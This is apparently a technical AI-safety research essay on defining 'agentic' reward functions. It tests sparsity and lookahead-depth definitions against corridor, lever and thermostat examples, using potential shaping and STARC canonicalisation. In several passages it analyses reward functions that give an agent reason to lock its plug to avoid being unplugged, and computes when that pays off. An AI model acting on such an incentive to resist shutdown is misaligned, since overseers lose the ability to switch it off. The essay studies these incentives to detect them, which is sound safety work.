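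Later work has made the cues more precise. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality* describes a now standard task with 12 short animations of two triangles, which bounce at random, move in coordination, or interact as if one were responding to the other's thoughts. People's use of words for intentions depends on the type of movement. Seventy-five years after the original study, researchers made 32 new films and showed them to 66 people for *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that films of this kind, which last only 13 to 23 seconds, can convey many plots besides conflict.

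Stories also have a strong effect on judgements. *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* told participants that moving dots were children in a park, so that all of them would see the dots as alive. The researchers considered this more effective than giving the dots eyes or a direction to face. Someone collecting labels for reward functions wants to avoid this effect, which is the main reason to replace "prize" and "key" with letters.

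Efficiency seems to be among the earliest cues to agency. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed infants a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the small circle repeated its jump than when it took the straight path, which was now clear. The usual interpretation is that they had attributed a goal to the circle and expected it to take the shortest route. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports evidence that 9-month-olds already interpret an animated figure this way.

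A more recent experiment in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* found the same preference. Twenty-four 12-month-olds looked longer when a figure made a needless detour to an object than when it went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the results were about 324 times as likely if infants expect efficiency as if they do not. But the experiment before it found no support for the idea that infants understand helping as raising someone else's utility, so the expectation may be fairly narrow.

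Infant studies in this area don't always hold up. Gergely and two colleagues had reported that 14-month-olds copy an odd action only if the adult chose it freely, and took this as evidence that infants understand rational action. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, changed how eye-catching the surroundings were and got the opposite pattern, which suggests that distraction explains the original result. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a well-known study of false beliefs with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked towards the place where a person was about to act, so the task could not show what the children believed about that person. Neither result contradicts the jumping circle finding, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on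 any single measure of where infants look.

In adults and older children, the expectation of efficiency is part of a broader theory of how other people act. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe this theory as the assumption that agents maximise reward and minimise cost, given what they believe, and note that children reason this way by the age of five. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) formalised the theory in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. In three experiments, people watched an agent move through a simple maze and judged its goal. The paper models the observer as someone who knows how an approximately rational agent would act for each possible goal, and who uses Bayes' theorem to infer the goal from the action. The models predicted people's judgements well if they allowed for the different kinds of goal that people consider. An earlier paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, *Goal Inference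 as Inverse Planning*, had tested judgements made during the movement as well as afterwards.

Suppose an observer sees an agent in cell 2 of the corridor step forward and wants to infer whether its reward is that of the prize corridor or the button corridor. Assume the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(2Q), where Q is the action's optimal value, so it usually picks the better one. With the prize reward, forward is worth 0.81 and back 0.656, so the agent goes forward with probability 0.58. With the button reward, forward is worth 9 and back 10, so the probability is 0.12. If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the prize reward after the step is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.12), or 83%.

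The observer in this calculation infers which reward the agent has, but not whether that reward is agentic, because the model treats the figure as a planner under both hypotheses. Baker and colleagues mention that their framework could be extended to judge whether something is an intentional agent at all.

A more basic problem is that the judges in this research all saw behaviour, whereas the task here is to label reward functions. A film of the conveyor and a film of an optimal agent in the prize corridor would be identical, five steps forward and then the end, yet the two examples have different labels. They differ in what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, which a film of one run cannot show. The research therefore cannot supply labels, but it does identify things that mislead judges. In particular, someone who pictures the agent moving instead of reading the transition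 table will probably call the conveyor agentic, because its motion is direct and ends at a reward.

### Letting a definition overrule an intuition

Philosophers have long tested definitions against cases. If knowledge is justified true belief, then someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier knows what time it is. Most philosophers deny that she knows, so they reject the definition. In its simplest form, this method rejects any definition that conflicts with a clear intuition.

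Reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls, is less strict. One goes back and forth between principles and particular judgements, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. The shaped corridor got its label this way, when a principle overrode a first intuition, whereas with the conveyor a firm judgement about the case overrode the principle that the environment shouldn't matter. The method's weakness is that people with different starting points can reach different equilibria. The SPAR participant who held on to environment-independence could relabel the conveyor and have an equally consistent view.

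Rudolf Carnap went further in 1950 with what he called explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a particular use. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, as far as the other requirements allow, simple. The similarity need not be close. Zoologists replaced an everyday concept of fish that included whales with one that excluded them, because many more general statements hold for the narrower group, and nobody considers the exclusion of whales a mistake.

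A fruitful definition of agency would support theorems of the kind Skalse wants, for instance about which methods of reward learning tend to produce agentic reward functions. We could accept such a definition even if it classified the thermostat as agentic, but not if it classified the lever as agentic, because it would then no longer be about agency. For cases between these extremes, the judges' data help: we lose little by giving up an intuition that splits the judges or that disappears when letters replace the names. Because people could excuse every failed definition as "fruitful", it seems fair to ask for the theorem first.

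### The bottle cap

A related debate concerns how to define optimisation, which in AI safety means roughly steering the world towards outcomes that score well on some objective. It has no accepted formal definition, but according to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it". Under one type of definition, a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective scores higher than it would if the system did not exist or were randomly scrambled.

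Daniel Filan objected that a bottle cap fits this definition. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so by this definition it optimises for water in the bottle, yet it is just a rigid object. One could reply that the simplest description of the cap is "a rigid object of a certain shape", and exclude anything with such a description. Filan's second example, the liver, is harder to exclude because it is complicated. A liver's owner would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver optimises its owner's bank balance.

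Filan later found an error in the other direction, described in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In the example, a decent Go player is thinking hard about how to win, unaware that the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start to play badly. Removing the player would make a win more likely, so the definition denies that the player is optimising to win, which is absurd.

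The bottle-cap mistake is easy to make with reward functions. Suppose someone measures agency by the gap between the optimal value and the value of acting at random. The conveyor correctly gets 0. In the prize corridor, acting at random is worth about 0.17, so the gap is 0.48. The lever's gap is 10 − 5 = 5, about ten times the corridor's. The agent's choice at the lever makes a large difference to the result, as the cap does to the water, but it requires no foresight. Dividing the gap by the optimal value puts the two in the right order, with 0.5 for the lever and 0.74 for the corridor. But a panel of ten levers, only one of which gives a reward, then scores 0.9, above the corridor, and the shaped corridor has no score because its optimal value is 0.

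Alex Flint proposed defining optimisation as the tendency of a whole system to move from a wide range of configurations into a much smaller target set, and to keep doing so after disturbances. This avoids the comparison with an absent system. The capped bottle doesn't meet this definition because the water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule placed outside doesn't return. Filan thinks the definition also handles the Go player correctly, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

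One drawback of the revision is that a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley now counts as a weak optimising system. *Defining optimization* accepts this for attractors, the states into which a system settles, and reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class, a choice Carnap would probably have approved of. A more troubling criticism is that the verdict depends on how one draws the sets. A bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, is an optimising system if the starting range includes the molecules in the room, but not if it includes only those already in the bottle.

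### Turning intuitions into tests

Cases like the bottle cap come up one at a time. In 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman took a more systematic approach, picking out five recurring topics in the literature on goal-directedness and turning each into a test for proposed definitions. They credit Vanessa Kosoy with the underlying idea that intuitions are to philosophy what experimental data are to science. On this view, a theory should match our intuitions in simple cases and needs good grounds for any exception. Their tests concern systems, and not all of them apply to reward functions.

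| Topic | Test for a definition of goal-directedness | Use for reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| What goals are | Not every utility function counts as a goal | Some reward functions must come out as non-agentic |
| Explanation | The more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal should improve on a mechanical explanation of it | Applies to the optimal policy |
| Generalisation | Adaptation to a changed environment should increase with goal-directedness | Applies to optimal policies across several environments |
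| Far-sightedness | The timescale of the goal should increase with goal-directedness | Applies directly |
| Competence | Efficiency should increase with goal-directedness, but only a minimal ability to reach the goal is necessary | None, since only a system can be efficient |

The first test draws on Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Shah gives picking actions that start with the letter A as an example of something that should not count as a goal. The reward in the button corridor is of the same kind, because it depends only on the action and not on what the action brings about.

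The fourth test concerns far-sightedness, which Shimi and colleagues found to be a requirement almost only among writers on AI alignment. Neuroscientists and the philosopher Daniel Dennett accept that behaviour can be goal-directed however short its horizon, and Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as having beliefs and desires. AI safety researchers and psychologists might therefore disagree predictably about the thermostat. Researchers who recruit only one of these groups for a study should at least say so.

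The tests can quickly rule out a type of definition, but they are imprecise. For example, no definition can fail the test "Generalisation should increase with goal-directedness" until someone has a measure of generalisation. The lever example is more precise, because a one-line calculation can show that a formula gets it wrong.

### Whether agency is one thing

A serious objection to the whole exercise is that "agentic" may not name a single property. Richard Ngo breaks goal-directed agency down into six traits: self-awareness, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large scales, coherence and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have much of one and little of another. Satellite navigation, for instance, judges routes partly by their outcomes, since it takes traffic into account, but has hardly any of the other traits. If agency is a combination of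 traits like these, there may be no answer to which of two systems is more agentic until someone decides how much each trait counts, and facts about the systems don't determine that choice.

Some social scientists deny that agency is a property of a system. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to each other and to machines in particular social situations, and that it makes no sense to measure how much of it a model has. They cite an experiment in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), an AI research paper, reaches a related conclusion. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

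Asking about reward functions instead of systems leaves fewer properties mixed together in the judgement. A reward function cannot be self-aware or flexible, and one that assigns a single number to every outcome can hardly be incoherent. But planning, dependence on outcomes and scale all have counterparts in a reward function, and one can be present without the others. In the thermostat example, this happens with planning and dependence on outcomes.

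The argument from attribution seems weaker here, because once the environment, the discount factor and the formula are fixed, everyone who does the calculation gets the same number. Observers can still disagree about the labels and about whether the formula should be called "agency", and Timaite and Castelle may well be right about the word. But the part of Skalse's question that matters for safety is whether a reward function gives an agent a reason to lock its plug in place, which does not depend on what anyone calls it.

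Another reply is to replace the single score with a profile that has separate numbers for planning, self-preservation and so on. This loses no information, but some pairs of reward functions then can't be ranked, because one scores higher on planning and the other on self-preservation. If reward functions that require long plans nearly always reward self-preservation too, such conflicts will be rare and one number will be enough for most purposes. Nine examples are too few to test this, but thousands of random reward functions would be enough, since computing a profile requires no labels.

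The objection probably rules out a single definition that fits every use of the word, but a definition can still serve one stated purpose if the labels serve the same purpose. The judges' written reasons help show whether they do. If half the judges mention planning and the other half mention staying in operation, the researcher should ask two separate questions and test each definition only against the answers to the question it was meant to address.

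## Checking that a definition ignores changes that do not matter

A reward function is a table of numbers. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares these numbers to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that the whole table expresses, so the many different tables that order behaviour in the same way all mean the same thing.

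If "agentic" describes preferences, a definition has to classify both tables the same way. Otherwise, rewriting an agentic reward function could make it non-agentic without changing the agent's behavior.

"The same preferences" has to mean the same ranking of all policies, because sharing an optimal policy is not enough. Suppose the corridor has no prize, and the agent instead gets −1 whenever it chooses back. The optimal policy is still to always go forward, as in the prize corridor. But this reward depends only on the button pressed, like the one in the button corridor, and most people would probably call it a reflex too. The prize and the penalty rank other policies differently. All ways of never arriving are worth 0 with the prize, but with the penalty, choosing back forever in cell 0 is worth −10 and pacing between cells 3 and 4 is worth about −3.5. The full ranking also matters for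 agents that learn imperfectly and end up with a suboptimal policy.

### Potential shaping

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is the potential. To see why the ranking survives, write out the new return G' of a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and whose old return was G:

G' = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so after n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ has only finitely many values. Therefore G' = G − Φ(s₀). The return of every run from the same start state changes by the same amount, whatever the agent does, and so does the expected return of every policy.

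In the shaped corridor, Φ(s₀) is 0.6561. Shaping lowers the value of walking straight to the prize from 0.6561 to 0, and the value of wasting one step in cell 0 first from 0.5905 to −0.0656. The gap between the two values does not change.

The derivation depends on two conditions. One is that terminal states have a potential of 0, because if a run ends after n steps, no later term cancels γⁿΦ(sₙ). If cell 5 had a potential of −2 and the other potentials stayed the same, walking straight to the prize would be worth −1.18 and choosing back forever in cell 0 would be worth −0.66, so the agent would do better by never reaching the prize.

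The other condition is that all the policies start from the same place. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that if two patterns of behaviour have different starting distributions, some potential reverses the preference between them. Shaping the prize corridor removes such a preference, though it doesn't reverse it. Before shaping, starting in cell 4 is worth 1 and starting in cell 0 is worth 0.6561, but after shaping both are worth 0.

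Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless at the lever but not in the prize corridor, because of the rule about terminal states. With γ = 0.9, adding c is the same as shaping with Φ = −10c in every state. The corridor's final cell would need that potential too, but it is terminal, so the rule does not allow it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping and proved that it preserves optimal policies. They also proved that any other added reward can change the optimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. Their aim was practical, since extra rewards can speed up learning, and they traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. The corridor can reproduce such a bug if every step forward earns a bonus of 0.3. An agent in cell 4 then gets 1.3 for taking the prize and 1.42 for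 pacing between cells 3 and 4 forever. Potential shaping avoids this because the return trip cancels the bonus from the trip out.

### Scaling, redistribution and the complete list

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Reducing the reward for pulling the lever from 1 to 0.5 halves the return of every policy, from 10 to 5 for the best one, but does not change how the policies rank.

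S'-redistribution, named after the random next state S', changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same. When the thermostat doesn't heat, it gets a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and giving it a flat 0.5 instead would change no policy's expected return. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. Heating never leaves the room cold, so setting the reward for heating and ending up cold to 1,000 would have no effect.

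Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. This result holds for a finite environment with fixed transitions, a fixed discount factor and no unreachable states.

The theorem explains the earlier finding that in the thermostat's room, a reward for comfort is equivalent to a reward for pressing the heat button. The button reward is 1 for heating and 0 for not heating. Scaling it by one half gives 0.5 and 0. Shaping with a potential of −5 in both states adds 0.5 to each, giving 1 and 0.5. Redistribution then produces the reward for comfort by replacing the flat 0.5 for not heating with 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 if it ends up cold.

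The proof works by counting dimensions, and the prize corridor is small enough to show the count. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of ten numbers, the average rewards for each pair of cell and action. Each weight is how often the policy uses that pair, with later uses discounted. Redistribution is defined as any change to the rewards that leaves the ten averages the same. The weights of all possible policies span six dimensions, so there are 10 − 6 = 4 independent ways to change the averages without changing any policy's return. Shaping with a potential of 0 in the start cell accounts for all four, because it has one free value for each of cells 1 to 4. The remaining changes alter the returns but keep the policies in the same order. Because returns are linear in the weights, the only such changes are multiplying the returns by a positive factor, which is scaling, and adding a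 constant to them, which comes from giving the start cell a nonzero potential.

### One environment or all of them

Whether a definition should ignore all three operations depends on its scope. In *Joar questions*, Skalse suggests that a definition relative to one environment should ignore all three, "and perhaps only" those. A definition meant to hold across environments should ignore scaling and shaping, because they preserve the ranking under any transitions. Such a definition still has to fix a discount factor, since γ appears in the shaping formula.

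Redistribution is different because it depends on the transitions. If the heater breaks and heating leaves the room cold half the time, the previously harmless reward of 1,000 dominates the other rewards. A definition that ignored redistribution in every environment would not be useful. Redistribution can set the reward for heating and ending up cold to any number if heating always works, and the reward for heating and ending up comfortable to any number if heating never works. Doing this for every action can turn any reward function into any other in two steps, so the definition would classify every reward function the same way.

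The prize corridor and the conveyor, which have the same reward function but different labels, show the drawback of each choice. On the conveyor, all policies do equally well, so by the theorem the prize is equivalent to a reward of 0 everywhere and to a penalty of 1 for arriving. It is hard to see how preferences could be agentic if they give the agent no reason to choose one action over another.

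The SPAR participant, however, argues for ignoring the environment on safety grounds. Adding a reverse gear to the conveyor turns it into the prize corridor, so the verdict on the conveyor no longer applies. A verdict that holds only for the original environment gives no warning of this.

It is also hard to get that warning from a definition that doesn't depend on the environment, at least for reward functions inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that the standard ways of inferring reward functions cannot guarantee the right optimal policies once the transitions or the discount factor change. If a definition classifies the thermostat's reward for comfort as agentic and a reward for pressing the button as non-agentic, then its classification of a function inferred in the original room depends on a detail that the data did not determine.

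The relative version seems better for testing definitions on small examples because it can agree with both labels and comes with a complete list of changes to check. The safety worry is then a reason to recompute the verdict in each environment where the system might operate, though this requires knowing those environments in advance.

A definition for all environments also has no complete list of changes to ignore. Skalse and Abate show that changes other than scaling and shaping can preserve the ranking in every environment. Their example, adapted to a thermostat, has two reward functions that give reward only for heating while the room is cold. One gives 1 if the room stays cold and 0.5 if it becomes comfortable, and the other gives 0.5 and 1, respectively.

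Whatever the transitions, a policy's value under each function is how often it heats a cold room, multiplied by some positive number. That number is 0.5 for one function and 1 for the other with a working heater, and 0.75 for both with a heater that works half the time. Both functions therefore always rank policies the same way. Scaling cannot turn one function into the other, because it would have to double one reward and halve the other. Shaping cannot either, because any potential other than 0 would also change the rewards for not heating, which are 0 in both functions. A definition that ignores scaling and shaping could therefore still treat two equivalent reward functions differently, and the complete conditions for equivalence were still an open problem in 2025.

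A candidate can also pass this check because it ignores the reward function entirely. The participant in *Joar questions* correctly argues that a definition built on curiosity and empowerment ignores redistribution, because both quantities depend on the transitions, which redistribution doesn't alter. But neither quantity depends on the reward function, so the definition would also ignore the difference between the prize corridor and the button corridor. A tester therefore also needs to confirm that the verdict can change when the preferences do.

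### Sparsity as the first candidate

Skalse's suggestion that agentic reward functions might simply be sparse is easy to test. The measure is the share of state-action pairs in each example that have a non-zero average reward. A reward function counts as agentic in the table if this share is below the chosen cut-off of 25%.

| Example | Pairs with a reward | Share | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
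| Key corridor | 1 of 12 | 8% | agentic | agentic |
| Prize corridor | 1 of 10 | 10% | agentic | agentic |
| Conveyor | 2 of 10 | 20% | agentic | non-agentic |
| Room reward | 2 of 9 | 22% | agentic | agentic |
| Off reward | 2 of 9 | 22% | agentic | non-agentic |
| Lever | 1 of 2 | 50% | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | 5 of 10 | 50% | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Shaped corridor | 5 of 10 | 50% | non-agentic | agentic |
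| Thermostat | 4 of 4 | 100% | non-agentic | disputed |

Sparsity matches five of the eight undisputed labels, one more than a definition that always gives the same answer. A cut-off of 15% would match six, but only someone who had already seen the labels would have a reason to choose it. No cut-off matches all eight, because the room reward and the off reward have the same share but different labels.

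The shaped corridor is the most damaging error, because sparsity gives it and the prize corridor opposite verdicts and so fails the invariance check. (The same shaping causes difficulties for definitions based on planning.)

### Canonical forms as a remedy

One way to repair such a candidate is to rewrite each reward function in a standard form before applying the formula. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", develops a three-step method of this kind to measure the distance between reward functions.

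The first step, canonicalisation, removes the effects of shaping and redistribution. One version uses the values V of a fixed policy, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for every reward function compared. It replaces each reward with the average of R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s') over the possible next states. The second step, normalisation, removes the effect of scaling by dividing the result by its size. A convenient measure of size is the difference between the expected returns of the best and worst policies. The last step measures the distance between the two standardised tables, for instance as the square root of the summed squared differences.

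If the fixed policy is "always forward", the values of cells 0 to 4 in the prize corridor are 0.6561, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Going forward from cell 4 then has a canonical reward of 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and going back from cell 1 has 0 − 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.6561 = −0.139. Canonicalising all the rewards in this way gives the reward table of the shaped corridor. In the shaped corridor, always going forward is worth 0 from every cell, so canonicalisation leaves its table unchanged and the two corridors have the same canonical rewards.

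Always going forward is also worth 0 everywhere in the button corridor, so its table stays as it is. All the forward rewards are 0 in all three cases, which leaves five numbers for each example, the rewards for going back. The best and worst policies differ by 0.6561 in the prize and shaped corridors and by 10 in the button corridor, which gives:

| Going back from | Prize and shaped, canonical | Prize and shaped, normalised | Button, canonical | Button, normalised |
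|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | −0.066 | −0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cell 1 | −0.139 | −0.21 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cell 2 | −0.154 | −0.23 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cell 3 | −0.171 | −0.26 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cell 4 | −0.190 | −0.29 | 1 | 0.10 |

The prize corridor is at a distance of 0 from the shaped corridor and 0.73 from the button corridor. For comparison, it is 1.02 from its opposite, which gives a penalty of 1 for entering cell 5.

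Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments of 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for this version of STARC and 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure. Unlike STARC, EPIC is designed not to depend on the transitions and does not remove redistribution. For an environment that differs from the one used in training, the STARC paper recommends using the new environment's transitions.

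Exact results like those for the corridors require an environment small enough to solve. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances by sampling in a simulation with continuous states, they got 0.90 between a reward function and its shaped copy, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the reversed reward function was 1.71, so sampling still ranked the two correctly. Sampling can therefore make equivalent functions look different, and it helps to compare an estimated distance with the estimates for known cases.

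STARC measures distance, so it needs a reference point to serve as a definition of agency. Kapelko uses the distance from an ideal agentic reward function. But STARC's standard form can be combined with any formula, and this guarantees that equivalent reward functions get the same result in a given environment.

This guarantee is of little use for sparsity, because the share of non-zero rewards depends on the policy used for canonicalisation. The prize corridor and its shaped copy always have the same share, but with "always forward" it is 50%. With "always back", which never earns anything in the prize corridor, both take the form of the original prize corridor, and the share is 10%. With a policy that chooses at random, as in the STARC experiments, all ten rewards are non-zero.

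One could avoid that choice by taking the lowest share among all equivalent reward functions. This is 10% for both the prize corridor and the shaped corridor. The lever and the button corridor stay at 50%, and the key corridor stays at 8%. The room reward and the off reward both fall to 11%, because a single reward of 10 on arrival can replace an endless series of rewards of 1. The conveyor falls to 0, because its reward is equivalent to no reward. With the same 25% cut-off, the revised candidate gets six of the eight labels right, or seven if we add a rule that anything with a share of 0 is non-agentic.

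The revised definition no longer depends on how someone writes the reward function, but sparsity still doesn't measure agency. For the panel of ten levers, the lowest share is 10%, the same as in the prize corridor. The panel therefore counts as agentic under the revised definition, although the agent only has to pull the right lever. Sparsity measures how few actions earn reward, and the only action that does can require no preparation.

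## Definitions based on how far ahead one must plan

The number of future steps an agent must consider to choose well measures the preparation a reward requires more directly than the reward's sparsity does.

### Lookahead depth

Suppose an agent compares all k-step plans by the discounted reward it expects within those k steps. It takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again from its new state. The lookahead depth is the smallest k for which this agent is certain to act optimally from the start state onward, however it breaks ties. Under the simplest rule, a reward function is agentic if its lookahead depth is 2 or more.

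In the prize corridor, no four-step plan from cell 0 earns any reward, so an agent with k = 4 has no reason to go forward. With k = 5, one plan reaches the prize, and it begins with a step forward, so the depth is 5. In the conveyor, the agent cannot make a mistake, so it doesn't need to consider any rewards.

| Example | Lookahead depth | Verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize corridor | 5 | agentic | agentic |
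| Key corridor | 4 | agentic | agentic |
| Room reward | 2 | agentic | agentic |
| Shaped corridor | 1 | non-agentic | agentic |
| Lever | 1 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Button corridor | 1 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Off reward | 1 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Conveyor | 0 | non-agentic | non-agentic |
| Thermostat | 1 | non-agentic | disputed |

The rule gets seven of the eight undisputed labels right, two more than sparsity, and it correctly classifies the panel of levers as non-agentic. Its result also changes sensibly with the environment. If someone might unplug the thermostat's heater, the depth rises from 1 to 5, because locking the plug forgoes half a step's reward and the benefit takes time to exceed that loss. Heating first is worth more with k = 4 (3.00, versus 2.94 for locking first), but locking first is worth more with k = 5 (3.60, versus 3.43 for heating first).

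The rule classifies the off reward correctly partly by luck. If an empty waiting room made the off state as far away as the rewarded room, the off reward would also have a depth of 2, and the rule would classify it as agentic.

Two details of the definition are open to choice. Measuring depth from the worst state instead of the start state would give the key corridor a depth of 6, because an agent in cell 3 without the key needs six steps to fetch it and return. The key corridor would then rank above the prize corridor. The definition could also require longer lookahead to work. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately, and another earns nothing, then 2, then −5. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses correctly, but one that looks two steps ahead does not. Neither choice affects the verdicts on the nine examples.

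In *Joar questions*, the SPAR participant objects to the seemingly simpler approach of measuring how much of an action's value comes from the future. An agent can care a great deal about the future and still act reactively, for instance by always heading for the nearest marker. The lever example supports this objection, because nine-tenths of the value of pulling the lever comes from later pulls, yet the agent never needs to think about them.

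### How shaping defeats the rule

The one error in the table is enough to sink the rule, because the same thing can happen to any reward function. The shaped corridor uses the optimal values V* as its potential. With that potential, the average reward for taking action a in state s becomes

E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the action value under optimal behaviour. This difference, the optimal advantage, is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent that looks only at the next reward will therefore act optimally.

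In the key corridor, this shaping gives the first step back a reward of 0 and the first step forward −0.14, so the agent sets off for the key without considering either the key or the prize. In the room example, going to the hub earns 0 and going to the off state earns −9. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes the general result as shortening the planning horizon to one. Since shaping does not change how policies rank, any preferences between policies can be expressed by a reward function with a depth of at most 1.

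Shaping can also increase the depth. Sun and colleagues add up the shaped rewards over k steps, and the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. What remains is

(original rewards over k steps) + γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀).

Every plan starts from the same state s₀, so the agent maximises its k-step return plus γᵏ times the potential of the state where the plan stops. For any fixed k, a large enough potential at the wrong state can outweigh the real rewards.

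Suppose the off state has a potential of 2,000 and all other states have 0. Under the room reward, switching off now gives a reward of 1,800, and every further step in the off state gives −200. Over an infinite run these amounts cancel exactly, but an agent that looks 51 steps ahead doesn't count enough of the negative rewards and switches itself off, so the depth rises from 2 to 52. Similarly, a potential of 2 in cell 1 of the button corridor makes a one-step agent move forward and raises the depth to 2, so a pure reflex counts as agentic.

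The rule can therefore give either verdict on six of the eight undisputed examples, depending on how someone writes the reward. The exceptions are the lever and the conveyor, where all plans of the same length end in the same state, so no potential can favour one over another.

Between these extremes, how far ahead an agent must plan depends on how good the potential is. Sun and colleagues consider potentials that differ from the optimal values by ε. An agent that looks one step ahead can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ), while one that looks k steps ahead loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε falls from 9 for one step to 1.4 for five. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control (2025)* similarly reports that a robot arm with a learned, imperfect value function performed better when its controller looked further ahead.

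One can understand shaping as giving the learner information about how to satisfy preferences that stay the same. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards has the same effect on the updates as starting the learner with different estimates of its action values. Few people would say that starting with better estimates makes an agent's preferences less agentic.

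The problem could easily arise in practice. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a function to the answers. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward in each stretch. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best possible behaviour. In the paper's example, two stretches each earn −2, but one is the best the agent could do and the other sets it back by 4 points. People would probably prefer the first, which the usual assumption can't explain.

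If Knox and colleagues are right, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, and a perfect fit would have a lookahead depth of at most 1 whatever people wanted. Applying the rule to Skalse's question of whether reward learning tends to produce agentic reward functions would then always give the answer "no". With an imperfect fit, the answer could depend on small errors. For example, if the learned rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent that plans far ahead may go round it forever.

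### Canonicalising first

An obvious fix is to convert each reward function to STARC's standard form before measuring its depth. A natural choice for the fixed policy in this conversion is one that picks every action with equal probability.

In the prize corridor, the values of cells 0 to 4 under this random policy are 0.17, 0.21, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. They rise towards the prize because a randomly wandering agent tends to reach it sooner from a nearer cell. In canonical form, going forward from cell 0 therefore earns 0.017 and going back earns −0.017. The next reward alone is now enough to identify the best action, so the depth is 1. The shaped corridor has the same canonical form and the same depth.

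This happens in the other agentic examples too. A random agent in the key corridor does better with the key than without it, so fetching the key has the higher canonical reward. In the room example, the hub is worth 3.3 to a random agent and the off state is worth 0. Choosing greedily by the next canonical reward is optimal in all eight undisputed examples. The repaired rule therefore classifies all eight as non-agentic and gets four right, which is no better than ignoring the reward function.

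The canonical reward for an action is its advantage under the random policy. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement (2026)* proves that choosing actions by a policy's advantages gives the same choices as using its action values, because the two differ only by a constant in each state. Research on acting greedily on the random policy's action values therefore applies directly to the repaired rule.

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, observe that in grid worlds with a reward only at a single goal, the same actions have the highest value under the random policy as under the optimal one. They use this to generate training data without first solving each task. They focus on these grid worlds and on bandits, which are one-state problems like the lever.

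*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more surprising case. When a language model writes a solution to a maths problem, each piece of text it adds leads to a state it can reach in only one way, so the states form a tree. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. The value of an action under the random policy is therefore the probability that random choices after it lead to a correct solution, which is zero only if no correct solution remains possible. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value never enters a dead end while a correct solution is still possible, which is why greedy choice can be optimal.

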